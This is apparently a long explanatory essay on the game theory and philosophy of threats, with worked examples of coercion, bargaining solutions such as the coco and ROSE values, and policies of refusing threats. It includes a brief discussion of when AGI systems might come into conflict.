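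The nuclear danger makes the challenger more reluctant to start a war and the defender more reluctant to fight one, so the defender may need more conventional forces than before to make its threat to fight believable. Schram also suggests that the danger of a drawn-out war may have encouraged the Soviet Union to crush the Hungarian revolution of 1956 quickly, whereas earlier theories would have predicted restraint.

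### Executions that neither side wanted

If Bob knew everything about Alice, he would pay her when she was committed and ignore her when she wasn't, and no threat would be carried out. Fearon (1995) asked the corresponding question about states in *Rationalist explanations for war*. He wanted to know why rational leaders would fight when the costs of war mean there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, the first would win a war with probability 60 per cent, and fighting would cost each of them 10. War is then worth 50 to the first and 30 to the second, so any division that gives the first country between 50 and 70 leaves both better off.

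One of his answers is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. Bob can face the same problem. Suppose that of every 100 people who threaten him, 30 have a reputation to protect and would carry out their threats, while the other 70 are bluffing. All of them say they are serious, because the bluffers lose nothing by saying so. Bob can't tell them apart, and a 30 per cent risk is below his critical risk, so he refuses everyone. The 30 then carry out their threats, though Bob would gladly have paid each of them if he had known who they were.

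Those who are serious could prove it, but doing so can put them at a disadvantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, many Russians despised the Japanese military. Fearon cites the historian Ian Nish, who suggested that the Japanese army's deliberate secrecy may have contributed to this. The secrecy may have had military value, but it also hid facts that could have made Russia more cautious.

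Fearon's other main explanation is that the parties may be unable to commit to a settlement they both prefer. Suppose the first country would win a war today with probability 80 per cent, but only 30 per cent next year, with the same stakes and costs as before. Fighting now is worth 70 to it. Next year the second country could get 60 by fighting, so it won't leave the first with more than 40. The second country would promise the first 75 today to avoid a war that would leave it with only 10 itself. But unless something will force the second country to keep that promise next year, the first does better to attack now.

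Threats are prone to this problem because the target is paying for restraint. If Bob pays 40 and Alice can return next month with the same demand, his payment protects him for only a month. He may refuse to pay an amount he would have paid to be rid of her for good. Schelling observed that a threat of massive destruction deters an enemy only if it comes with an implicit promise not to destroy him if he complies. A threatener may therefore get nothing, even when her threat is very believable, if the target does not believe she will hold back once he complies.

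A third explanation is that the parties can't divide what they are fighting over, such as a holy site. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Fearon found this less convincing because most disputes involve several issues and the parties could always draw lots. But the loser of the draw may then prefer to fight, and the problem is again that nobody can enforce the agreement.

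### Demands set too high

Alice also chooses how much to ask for, and a larger demand is more likely to be refused. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* models this trade-off with a version of the ultimatum game. The coercer demands part of something the target already owns, without knowing how determined the target is. If the target refuses, the two fight a war in which the winner takes everything and both suffer losses.

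In a simpler version, Alice will carry out her threat whenever Bob refuses her demand, and she loses 10 by doing so. She doesn't know how much Bob would lose, only that the amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. He pays if she demands less than he would lose.

| Alice's demand | Chance that Bob refuses | Alice's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 14 |
| 45 | 45% | 20.25 |
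| 70 | 70% | 14 |

Her best demand is 45, so she knowingly accepts a 45 per cent chance of having to carry out a threat that hurts both of them. If that happens, it is not because anyone has miscalculated. If she asked for less, she would carry out the threat less often but earn less on average.

Sechser concludes, against conventional wisdom, that more powerful coercers make riskier demands, so their threats may fail more often, and that threats against highly resolved targets are more likely to succeed because coercers ask for less. Changing the numbers for Alice and Bob has similar effects. If Alice loses only 2 by carrying out her threat, which is one way of being more powerful, she demands 49 and Bob refuses 49 per cent of the time. If Bob is known to be tougher, losing between 0 and 50 when the threat is carried out, she demands 20 and he refuses 40 per cent of the time. Counting failed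 threats is therefore a poor way to judge who is weak, unless the count also records what each threatener demanded.

Sechser's main case is Stalin's attempt in 1939 to get territory from Finland without a war. To find out how much the Finns would concede, Soviet negotiators pointed to islands on a map and asked about them one by one, but the Finns recognized the tactic and refused to cooperate. Stalin rejected several counteroffers. The war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, although Finland ended up giving up more land than he had first demanded. Sechser's model leaves out counteroffers like the ones Stalin rejected and lets the target only accept or refuse. He presents the model as a first look at the problem.

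### Two people pretending to be stubborn

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, studied bargaining in which both sides try to look immovable. In their model, each bargainer has a small chance of being an obstinate type who insists on a fixed share and never gives way. A flexible bargainer can gain by imitating that type, because the other side may give in first.

Suppose two heirs are dividing 10 and each demands 6, so whoever concedes gets 4. Delay reduces the value of the inheritance by 5 per cent a week. A flexible heir who holds out for a week instead of conceding loses 5 per cent of 4, which is 0.2, but gains 2 if the other gives in. Holding out is therefore just worthwhile if the other concedes with a probability of about 10 per cent a week. In equilibrium, a rival who doesn't know whether an heir is flexible or obstinate expects him to concede with this probability,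 which leaves the rival indifferent between waiting and conceding. Because obstinate heirs never concede, flexible ones must concede at a higher rate than 10 per cent.

As the weeks pass without a concession, each heir looks more likely to be obstinate, and the flexible ones have to concede ever faster to keep the overall rate the same. If each heir had a 5 per cent chance of being obstinate at the start, any flexible heir will have given in after about 30 weeks. On average, a flexible heir does no better than if he had taken 4 on the first day, because delay uses up the rest. One time in 400, both heirs are obstinate and never settle. If delay hurts one heir more than the other, he is in the weaker position, and with some probability he concedes at the very start.

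Strikes work similarly. The union carries out its threat one day at a time, each day costs both sides money, and each side hopes the other will be the first to conclude that waiting is pointless. Such a standoff can happen even when both sides know how much the dispute is costing, because neither knows whether the other is capable of giving in.

### Would more capable agents do better?

Several of these failures happen because the parties cannot inspect each other or hold each other to promises. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a sequence by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), Clifton asks which of these failures would remain between artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broadly human abilities or better. Two AGIs might be able to inspect copies of each other, or jointly build a successor whose only goal is to carry out a treaty.

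In principle, these abilities could solve both of Fearon's main problems. When parties can prove facts about themselves, those with the most impressive facts have reason to reveal them, and the rest must then do the same or let others assume the worst. This fails if proving one's strength also exposes a weakness, as when revealing a secret weapon would help an opponent learn to defeat it. Clifton suggests that the agents could let copies of themselves examine each other and report back only what is needed for a deal. He argues that with commitments of this kind, an equilibrium without waste is always available.

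He gives three reasons why private information and weak commitments could still cause conflict. Early systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they could inspect each other or redesign themselves. Developing more transparent successors might take so long that a system would fall behind its rivals. And the only way to learn how willing very complex agents are to fight might be to run resource-intensive simulations of them. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* predicts that information failures will be especially likely between AI systems and people, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the systems are hard to interpret.

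According to Clifton, agents would still sometimes make incompatible commitments even with perfect transparency, because they will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. Conditional commitments could reduce the damage, for example by requiring a second round of bargaining if the first commitments clash.

Some agents might also have preferences that reduce their losses from conflict. If Alice gained 1 for every 20 that Bob lost, she would lose 5 instead of 10 by carrying out her threat. Clifton thinks it unlikely that an agent would lose nothing from conflict, but even mild spite leaves fewer settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. He suggests that training could favour spite if it rewarded systems for doing better than their opponents instead of for doing well.

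Clifton also warns that small improvements in credibility could make things worse, even if perfect credibility and disclosure would make them better. For example, suppose easier commitment meant that 35 of the 100 people who threatened Bob would carry out their threats, rather than 30. Bob would still refuse them all, and would suffer five more carried-out threats. Once the number passed 40, he would start paying everyone, including the bluffers.

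## How far bargaining solutions reward the power to harm

So far, Alice has named a price and Bob has either paid it or refused. If they can haggle, the price of leaving him alone becomes a bargaining problem in which Alice can shift the disagreement point by choosing what she will do to him if the talks fail. Nash's 1950 theory did not cover such cases, but he extended it to them in 1953. Under the extended theory, Bob pays Alice 45 just to be left alone.

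### Nash's model with variable threats

In Nash's 1953 model, each player first commits to what she will do if there is no agreement. The players learn each other's commitments and then play the demand game, in which each names the payoff she wants. If their demands are incompatible, they must carry out the plans they committed to. Nash called these plans threats, but "fallback" is a clearer word because a plan can be harmless, such as going home.

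Even a player who is sure the talks will succeed has to choose her fallback carefully, because the two players' fallbacks determine the disagreement point, and the settlement depends on that point. According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), Nash showed that this game of choosing fallbacks always has an equilibrium and leads to a single disagreement point.

The calculation is simplest when utility is transferable, meaning that the players value money at its face amount and can pay each other. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, set it out as follows. Suppose the fallbacks would leave Alice with a and Bob with b, and the largest total the two could reach together is s. Agreement gains them s − a − b, which they split equally, so Alice gets

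a + ½(s − a − b) = ½s + ½(a − b),

and Bob gets ½s − ½(a − b). Only the difference between a and b matters. Alice therefore chooses her fallback to make a − b as large as possible, and Bob chooses his to make it as small as possible. Their interests in this contest are exactly opposed, which makes it a zero-sum game. Every such game has a value, here written δ, which Alice can guarantee herself and Bob can stop her from exceeding. The solution is

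½s + ½δ for Alice and ½s − ½δ for Bob.

In the running example, the best total is 0, reached when Alice leaves Bob alone. If her fallback is to leave him alone, her payoff minus his is 0. If her fallback is to harm him, she gets −10 and he gets −100, so the difference is 90. Bob can do nothing to her, so δ is the larger difference, 90. Alice therefore gets 45 and Bob gets −45. Each is 55 better off than if she had harmed him, and in that sense they split the gains equally.

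Suppose Bob would lose 1,000 instead of 100, perhaps because Alice has found something he cares about more. The difference is now 990, and he pays her 495. Each extra unit of harm she can do to him raises his payment by half a unit.

Her own loss counts against her at the same rate. If she lost 60 by harming Bob, she would get 20, and if she lost 100 or more, she would get nothing. With a take-it-or-leave-it demand, she could collect 40 even if she would lose 200 by carrying out the threat. When they haggle, Bob can use the fact that disagreement would hurt her too.

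An older method, due to Lloyd Shapley, ignores the harm a threat would do to the person making it. It starts from what each player can guarantee alone, 0 for Alice and −100 for Bob, and gives her 50 even if harming him would reduce her own payoff by 1,000. Shapley himself saw this problem. Kohlberg and Neyman prefer a correction by John Harsanyi because it takes that harm into account. For two players, it agrees with Nash's solution. In one of Kohlberg and Neyman's games, the first player would get 1 and the second 5 if each acted in their own interest. But the first player can choose an action that leaves both with 0, and this raises her share to 3. If the same action could leave her with −1, her share falls to 2.5.

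Backward induction would give Alice nothing, since after a refusal she would rather drop the threat. Kohlberg and Neyman acknowledge that equilibrium analysis disregards such threats, but argue that Bob can't disregard them when he and Alice are working out a joint plan. Their argument is convincing only if something holds Alice to her threat, as Nash's model assumes. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, extend the analysis to players who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts, and find enforcement much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off game.

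### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai (2011) derive the same payoffs differently in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*. They split any two-player game with transferable utility into a cooperative part, in which both players get the average of their payoffs, and a competitive part, in which each gets half the difference between her payoff and the other's. A player's cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, is the highest payoff possible in the cooperative part plus her value in the competitive part.

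In their example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport with 40 customers and a beach with 100. The first seller makes $1 a hot dog and the second makes $2. If they choose the same place, they share the customers.

| | Second seller at airport | Second seller at beach |
|---|---|---|
| **First seller at airport** | 20, 40 | 40, 200 |
| **First seller at beach** | 100, 80 | 50, 100 |

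The sellers earn the most together, 240, when the first is at the airport and the second is at the beach, so the cooperative part is worth 120 to each. In the competitive part both go to the beach, which is worth −25 to the first seller and 25 to the second. Adding the two parts gives a coco value of 95 for the first seller and 145 for the second. The sellers get these amounts if the second takes the beach and pays the first 55.

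Neither of them has threatened the other. Without a deal, each would earn more at the beach whatever the other did, so the coco value is based on fallbacks they would have chosen anyway. Alice's fallback is something she would rather not do, but the formula treats the two cases the same way.

Kalai and Kalai justify the coco value with a set of conditions and prove that no other rule meets them all. When neither player has private information, five are enough:

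- The players reach the largest possible total.
- Adding a constant to one player's payoff in every outcome adds the same constant to her share.
- A player who comes out ahead of the other in every outcome gets at least as large a share.
- Adding an option that only mixes existing ones at random changes nothing.
- Gaining an option never lowers a player's share.

In the running example, these conditions require Bob to pay Alice 45. Giving Bob an extra option, "settle", which ends the game with 45 for Alice and −45 for him, can't lower his share. The best total is still 0, so the new option can't raise her share. Removing Alice's option of leaving him alone, so that she harms him unless he settles, can't raise her share either. In the resulting game, she finishes exactly 90 ahead of Bob whether she harms him (−10 against −100) or he settles (45 against −45), so her share must be at least 90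 more than his. The two shares add up to 0, so she gets at least 45. Since neither change could have raised her share, she must also get at least 45 in the original game. A similar argument from Bob's side shows that she can't get more.

### The case against paying for it

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the forum author Diffractor accepts the coco value for hot-dog sellers but objects to it as a general rule because it encourages people to invent nastier ways of hurting each other. For example, if one player gains an option that she doesn't care about but the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid, she can demand $500 for not using it.

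Suppose Alice and Bob have no way of hurting each other until a weapon becomes available for 200. Firing it costs the user 10 and the victim 1,000. If only Alice buys one, she gets 495 from Bob and is 295 ahead after paying for it. If both buy one, neither has an advantage, so no money changes hands and each is 200 poorer. Each does better by buying whatever the other does, so both buy, and together they waste 400 even though neither fires.

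Diffractor traces the problem to the condition that gaining an option never lowers a player's share. In the proof, this condition lets Alice claim as much as she would get if she had no choice but to harm Bob unless he settled. Bob might well concede that much to someone in that position, much as he would pay for shelter from a storm, but it doesn't follow that he should concede as much to someone who could leave him alone.

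In a shorter paper, *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), Kalai and Kalai defend the condition from the point of view of an arbitrator, who must know all the options to find the best total and so shouldn't punish players for revealing them. That is a good reason to reward a hot dog seller who reveals that she could also work at the airport, but the condition applies equally to a player who reveals a new way to hurt someone.

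Diffractor also complains that the fallbacks are insincere. Alice chooses hers only because she expects Bob to pay, and if talks sometimes failed, she would wish she had chosen another. One remedy is to require the fallbacks to form an equilibrium, so that each player would want to carry out her own if talks failed. Alice's fallback is then to leave Bob alone, and he pays nothing. But a game can have many equilibria, and Diffractor had no principled way to choose among them or to extend the idea beyond two players.

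This remedy also makes the payment jump when Alice's preferences change slightly. If she lost 1 by harming Bob, she would get nothing. If she gained 1, harming him would be her sincere fallback, and she would get 50.5. A commenter on the post noted that this gives agents an incentive to change their preferences before bargaining, but didn't think the objection was very strong. The same commenter defended the coco fallbacks, arguing that the threat is not absurd because an agent that can choose its whole policy in advance can choose to carry it out. The commenter also suggested basing the disagreement point on what actually happens when bargaining fails, but people seldom find out what would have happened in the conflicts they avoid.

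### The ROSE value

In 2022, Diffractor proposed a replacement called the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. It gives each player the average of what they would get by moving first and by moving second.

The player who moves first commits to an action, assuming the other will do what is best for himself. She may also pay him just enough to do what is best for the two of them together, given her action. He can then propose an even better joint plan, guaranteeing her what she would have had without it and keeping the rest.

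Suppose the first hot-dog seller chooses her location first and takes the beach. The second seller would earn 100 by joining her but only 80 at the airport, so she pays him 20 to go to the airport and keeps 80. He then points out that they would earn 240 in total if they swapped places, guarantees her 80 and keeps 160. If the second seller chooses first, he takes the beach. The first seller could earn 50 by joining him but only 40 at the airport, so he pays her 10 to go there, which leaves her with 50 and him with 190. Averaging the two cases gives the first seller 65 and the second 175. The first seller does worse than under the coco value even though nobody has threatened anyone, so switching to ROSE also affects ordinary bargains.

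Under ROSE, Alice gets nothing in the running example. If she moves first, her best action is to leave Bob alone. If Bob moves first, he expects her to leave him alone, so he has no reason to pay. This holds even if his possible loss rises to 1,000. But if dumping waste would save her 10 and cost him 100, he pays her 10 whoever moves first, compared with 55 under the coco value. By the same logic, the baker who has already baked his loaf gets almost nothing for it, so ROSE still has the problem of choosing a baseline.

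Diffractor proved that everyone's ROSE value stays the same if every player gets buttons that destroy up to some fixed amount of the others' utility, as long as players can press them alongside any ordinary action without reducing their own utility. If the first seller pressed a button that destroyed 50 of the second seller's earnings wherever he worked, he would have 50 at the beach and 30 at the airport. He would still want 20 to move, so she would gain nothing by pressing it. Under the coco value, the same button would raise her share from 95 to 120.

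Under ROSE, unlike Nash's original solution, the disagreement point also matters only when it limits how much one side could demand before the other walked away. If two people have 10 to divide and no other money, both rules split it evenly when disagreement would leave each with 0, and both give the first person 7 when disagreement would leave her with 4 and the other with 0. But when disagreement would leave the first with 0 and the second with −100, Nash's rule gives the first all 10, while ROSE still gives her 5.

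The result about free destruction covers only harm that falls on the target whatever he does. Diffractor concedes that ROSE is weaker against conditional threats, which spare the target if he cooperates. If the first seller's button worked only when the second seller was at the beach, the second seller would move to the airport without being paid, and the first seller's ROSE value would rise from 65 to 75.

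Threats in bargaining are usually conditional. Suppose Alice can switch on a device that automatically harms Bob unless he hands over 40. If she moves first, she switches it on and he pays. If he moves first, he refuses, and she does best to leave it off. If each is equally likely to move first, she gets 20 on average. Diffractor's defence is that such threats reward the threatener in proportion to what she gains from them, not how much they would hurt, and Alice gets 20 whether Bob stands to lose 100 or 1,000. But if she can also choose how much to demand, she can demand more by threatening a worse harm.

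| What Alice can do | Alice's coco value | Alice's ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Harm Bob by 100 at a cost of 10 | 45 | 0 |
| Harm Bob by 1,000 at a cost of 10 | 495 | 0 |
| Save 10 by dumping waste that costs Bob 100 | 55 | 10 |
| Also set a device to harm Bob by 100 unless he pays 40 | 45 | 20 |

Diffractor later reported finding a different solution that avoids the problem with conditional threats, but said that much work remained. ROSE has other gaps. When the players can't pay each other, a single bargaining problem can have several ROSE solutions, and the players then have to bargain over which one to use. Diffractor has a clean proof that ROSE is the only rule meeting a short list of conditions, including immunity to free destruction, but only for cases in which one player acts and the other can only pay.

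### Threats as limits

Another way to reduce the reward for harm is to keep threats out of the disagreement point. Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, study bargaining among several people, any group of whom can leave and make its own arrangement. Their solution rules out settlements that would give every member of a group less than they could get by leaving, but it does not first subtract that amount when dividing the gains. They cite Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, who argued that an outside option gives a bargainer leverage only if it would leave her better off than the deal on the table.

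If one bargainer could get 4 elsewhere, and that 4 only sets a lower limit on what she will accept, she gets 5 instead of 7, because an even split already gives her more than 4. By the same reasoning, Alice has no leverage, since harming Bob would leave her with −10 and any deal worth 0 or more is better. Ray and Vohra don't draw that conclusion themselves. They use "threat" to mean only what a group can secure for its own members, and their model does not include what the group might do to everyone else.

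Nash's two-stage game is also still used. *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) restates it and derives an equivalent solution from a new kind of equilibrium, so this solution rewards the power to harm as much as Nash's does.

### Predictions and standards

As a prediction, 45 is what Alice can expect if she can bind herself, Bob knows her payoffs, and the two then bargain as equals. The prediction can also help someone who wants her to get less. If Alice were sure to be fined 50 for harming Bob, her share would fall to 20, and a fine of 90 would reduce it to zero. Kohlberg and Neyman use the same approach to calculate the value of an official's power to grant building permits. They do this to estimate what the official could extract in bribes, without endorsing bribery. But the prediction needs testing. Kalai and Kalai say they are not trying to describe how people behave, and they leave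 face-to-face bargaining experiments to future work.

If agents agree to follow the coco value, nobody carries out a threat, but they have an incentive to invest beforehand in ways of hurting each other. ROSE removes part of that incentive. However, if Alice already has a weapon and can bind herself to use it, she would give up 45 by accepting ROSE. She might agree to ROSE before knowing which of them would have the weapon, or settle for it later if she were sure that Bob would never pay more. If she binds herself and holds out for 45 while Bob insists on 0, she ends up with −10 and he ends up with −100.

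## Policies of refusing threats

A refusal policy is a standing rule for how often, if ever, to concede to threats. The simplest one is never to concede. Alice can get something out of Bob only if he is willing to pay, so if she knows that he never pays, she may not bother to threaten him, and he loses nothing. But if she threatens him anyway and carries out the threat, he loses 100 instead of the 40 he would have paid.

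### The case for never conceding

The argument assumes that Alice can predict how Bob would respond to a threat, and that she makes a threat only if she expects to gain from it. If she predicts that he will pay, she threatens him and he ends up with −40. If she predicts that he will refuse, she leaves him alone and he stays at 0. So Bob does better as someone who refuses.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an essay about a school of thought from the web forum LessWrong, describes a blackmailer who can predict your choices almost perfectly. He knows something embarrassing about you and threatens to publish it unless you pay him $100. He loses a little by making the threat, and he would not have made it unless he had predicted that you would pay. According to the essay, everyone agrees that if you could bind yourself beforehand not to pay, you should. The small loss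 from making the threat is enough to deter him if he expects no payment, even if he would lose nothing by publishing the secret.

Once Alice has made her threat and is bound to it, judging Bob's refusal as a single act no longer gives the same result as judging it as part of a policy. Bob loses 40 if he gives in and 100 if he refuses, and nothing he does now can change the fact that Alice threatened him. Refusing is therefore a mistake as a single act, unless it deters future threateners, but it is still part of the best policy he could have had.

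### Judging the act and judging the policy

Derek Parfit separated these two judgements with a story he called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man breaks into a house and hears the owner phoning the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. The man threatens to start shooting the owner's children, one by one, unless he gets the gold from the safe within five minutes. Handing over the gold is dangerous because the family could describe the robber's car, which gives him a reason to kill them all. Ignoring him is also dangerous because he may shoot one child to show that he is serious. The owner drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He says that he loves his children and asks the man to kill them. Threats and even torture are now useless, so the robber's best course is to flee.

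Parfit thought that taking the drug was plainly rational but that much of what the owner did under its influence was irrational. If he was right, it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

Philosophers writing about nuclear retaliation reached the same puzzle from the side of the one making the threat. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Gregory Kavka describes a nation that can deter an attack only if it really intends to retaliate, since its rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or spies. Yet if the attack came, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. David Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains*, described the paradox as a case in which it seems right to form an intention but wrong to fulfil it. One response is that forming the intention was wrong after all. David Gauthier argued instead that fulfilling it would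 be right. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, partly agreed with Gauthier, holding that a legitimate threat needs no separate justification when the time comes to carry it out, whereas Kavka and Lewis treated the threat and its execution as separate questions.

Gauthier's reasoning is clearest in his treatment of another of Kavka's puzzles. A rich man will pay you a million dollars if he believes at midnight that you intend to drink a toxin, which would make you ill for a day, the next morning. He is very good at detecting intentions, and he will pay before the morning, so by then you have nothing to gain from drinking. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier says that you should drink it anyway. He reasons that you would happily have let someone tie you down and pour the toxin into you to get the million, and deciding to drink it and then doing so is less trouble. He thinks it "mad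 not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

By then, however, Gauthier no longer thought that this reasoning supported threats. He compares two dealings between neighbouring farmers. In the first, you help me with my harvest because I have assured you that I will help with yours. When your turn comes, I would do better not to help, but even if I do, I am better off than if I had never given the assurance. In the second, I threaten to let the lane we share fall into ruin if you stop maintaining it. If you stop anyway, carrying out my threat leaves me worse off than dropping it, and worse off than if I had never made it. Gauthier concluded that keeping the assurance is rational and carrying out the threat normally is not. This undercut the defence of nuclear deterrence that he had published in 1984. Duncan MacIntosh summarises the change as a move from defending both assurances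 and threats to defending only assurances.

Gauthier's view allows more threats than this summary suggests, because he also considers policies. A firm might have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. One act of retaliation may lose it money, even counting the effect on its reputation, while the policy as a whole leaves it better off than having no policy. Gauthier thinks it is then rational for the firm to retaliate. Suppose Alice has threatened ten people, nine have paid her 40 each, and the tenth refuses. Carrying out the last threat would reduce her total from 360 to 350, but without the policy she would have had 0, so on Gauthier's test she should carry it out.

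The same test applies to targets, and Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argued against it with a case about a target. Alice and Bob are on a desert island, where each can see the other's intentions. Alice keeps trying to make Bob her slave by threatening to set off a bomb, and he makes himself into someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, she threatens to blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational for Bob to refuse and die. He later held that nobody need stick to a disposition once they know it has made their life go worse. Parfit then supposed that the disposition had already saved Bob's life once. On balance it has still made his life go better, so the revised view implies that he should refuse her the coconut and die, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach.

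Gauthier could weaken his claim further and say that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it is useful. Parfit argued that Gauthier would then have to accept that breaking a promise is rational whenever someone could gain by doing so secretly, even though he had set out to defend the rationality of keeping promises.

As Stephen Darwall describes the argument, Gauthier moved from the claim that people should accept a certain theory of rational conduct to the claim that the theory is correct. Parfit raises the further objection that a belief can be useful and false. Gauthier does have a practical point, because someone convinced that it would be irrational to retaliate, or to refuse, when the time came may be unable to sincerely intend to do it. Parfit allows that this may often be so, but thinks it shows only that a false belief would sometimes be convenient.

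This dispute matters less for bargaining than the participants' disagreement suggests, because Alice wants to know whether Bob will refuse, not whether his refusal would be rational. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* builds on this point by proposing that people commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and then regard a costly refusal as loyalty to that commitment rather than as a rational act.

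Changing the word doesn't remove the hard cases. The essay discusses one that the philosopher William MacAskill devised as an objection. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, has left you two boxes. Choosing the right-hand box will cover your living room in glitter. The left-hand box contains a bomb if he predicted that you would choose the right, and is empty if he predicted that you would choose the left. You can see the bomb. People whose policy is to choose the left-hand box almost always find it empty and avoid hours of cleaning, but you are the exception and will burn to death if you follow the policy. MacAskill takes this to refute any theory that recommends the left-hand box. The essay answers that a person who had really made the commitment would regard finding the bomb as terrible luck. Bob faces a milder version of this problem whenever he receives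 a threat that his policy should have prevented.

### Updateless agents

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its present information. It can act on that information as the policy specifies, but it doesn't use the information to reconsider the policy.

A coin toss shows the difference between ordinary and updateless agents. If the coin lands heads, a stranger asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if he predicts you would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth $450 on average before the toss, but once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $100. An ordinary agent that has made no commitment keeps its money, while an updateless agent pays. Similarly, an updateless Bob who has settled on refusing doesn't reconsider when Alice makes her demand.

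An updateless agent may give in to threats, depending on what it believed at the start. Suppose that of the people in a position to threaten Bob, a fraction u would do so whatever his policy was, and the rest would do so only if they predicted that he would pay. Anyone who threatens him will carry out the threat if he refuses. Paying gives him −40 in every case, and refusing gives him −100u on average. Refusing is therefore better if u is below 40 per cent, which is also his critical risk. If he thinks that half of these people would threaten him whatever his policy was, the best policy in advance is to pay.

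### Conceding just rarely enough

Bob doesn't have to choose between always paying and never paying. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, proposed an intermediate rule for the ultimatum game. Suppose the responder regards 5 each as fair and the proposer offers him 4 of the 10. If he always accepts, proposers will learn to offer 4 or less. If he always refuses, he gets nothing from anyone with a slightly different idea of fairness. Instead, he accepts with a probability p small enough that the proposer would have done at least as well by offering half. The proposer keeps 6 when he accepts, so he needs

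6p ≤ 5, or p ≤ 5/6.

In practice he stays slightly below 5/6, so that a fair offer is strictly better for the proposer. He accepts worse offers less often. An offer of 1 would leave the proposer with 9, which lowers the cap to 5/9, so he still accepts it more than half the time.

Under this rule, a proposer who sincerely believes that 6 is her fair share can offer 4 and still reach an agreement about five times in six. The rule does not aim to punish anyone, but she gains nothing by inflating her idea of what is fair. The responder has to keep his own standard fixed, because proposers could profit by waiting if he lowered it after every failed deal.

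Others have since extended the rule to Chicken and to threats. In the earlier game of Chicken, the expected 2 from a coin toss is a natural standard of fairness. Suppose the other driver has committed to going straight, which gets him 5 if Bob swerves and −100 if they crash. If Bob swerves with probability p, that driver expects 5p − 100(1 − p), and this is no more than 2 if

105p ≤ 102, or p ≤ 102/105.

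Bob can therefore swerve about 97 per cent of the time and still leave the other driver with no reason to reject the coin toss.

For Alice's threat, the standard is the 0 she would have had by leaving Bob alone. If he pays with probability p, she expects 40p − 10(1 − p), so the condition is

50p ≤ 10, or p ≤ 10/50.

Bob can pay at most one time in five without making it worthwhile for Alice to threaten him. In general, if Alice demands D and would lose k by carrying out the threat, he can pay at most a fraction k/(D + k) of the time. If she demanded only 5, the limit would rise to 10/15, or two times in three. If she made the original demand of 40 but would lose only 1 instead of 10 by carrying out the threat, the limit would fall to 1/41. If she would lose nothing, he could never pay.

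The table shows what happens to the responding player if the other side goes ahead in spite of the rule.

| What the other side does | Cap on giving in | Expected payoff at the cap | Payoff from never giving in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers 4 out of 10 | 5/6 (83%) | 3.3 | 0 |
| Offers 1 out of 10 | 5/9 (56%) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Goes straight in Chicken | 102/105 (97%) | −3.8 | −100 |
| Demands 40, would lose 10 by executing | 10/50 (20%) | −88 | −100 |
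| Demands 40, would lose 1 by executing | 1/41 (2.4%) | −98.5 | −100 |

Partial refusal prevents nearly all the damage in Chicken but very little against Alice, because a crash hurts the other driver badly, while carrying out the threat hurts Alice little. Bob loses 40 a fifth of the time and 100 the rest of the time, an average of 88. If Alice can carry out her threat at little loss to herself, he might do almost as well by refusing outright. The cap on how often he pays also doesn't depend on how much he would suffer. If Alice could do 1,000 of harm instead of 100 at the same loss to herself, he would still pay at most one time in five, and his expected loss would be 808.

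Bob also has to follow the dice, which is hard for the same reason it would be hard for Alice to follow a coin toss that decided whether she carried out her threat. If the roll requires him to refuse and she is bound to carry out the threat, he would rather pay. If she expects him to ignore the roll and pay, his rule no longer deters her.

### Poor prediction and unknown payoffs

So far, Alice has known Bob's policy. Suppose instead that she mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability e, and a payer for a refuser with the same probability, and threatens whoever she thinks will pay. A refuser then expects to lose 100e and a payer 40(1 − e), so refusing is better only if e is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. If she is wrong one time in five, Bob expects to lose 20 by refusing and 32 by paying. At two times in five, he expects to lose 40 by refusing and 24 by paying.

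The threatener learns little from Bob's declaration that he never pays, because people who would pay have every reason to say the same thing. Parfit made a similar point about dispositions in general. It would be best for Bob to appear to ignore threats while remaining free to pay. He needs the real disposition only because others can partly tell what he would actually do.

If Alice can't tell which individuals would pay, she can still go by how often people pay. Threatening a random target is worthwhile if more than one in five pays. Bob's refusal then doesn't protect him from being threatened. It leaves him 60 worse off than paying would, and Alice becomes only very slightly less likely to threaten other people. Because the benefit goes to others, each target may prefer that the others refuse.

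To refuse only some of the time, Bob also needs information about Alice. Suppose he believes that she would lose 10 by carrying out the threat, and so pays one time in five, but she would actually lose only 1. She then expects to gain 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 1 = 7.2 by threatening him, so his rule doesn't deter her. Alice therefore benefits if Bob overestimates her loss, although threateners who want to be believed usually benefit when the target thinks their loss would be small. Bob can protect himself by basing his rule on the smallest loss he considers plausible. If he has no idea what she stands to gain or lose, the safe way to deter her is never to pay.

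That advice applies only to threats under the cost test. A borrower who ignores a lender's genuine warning of repossession simply loses the house.

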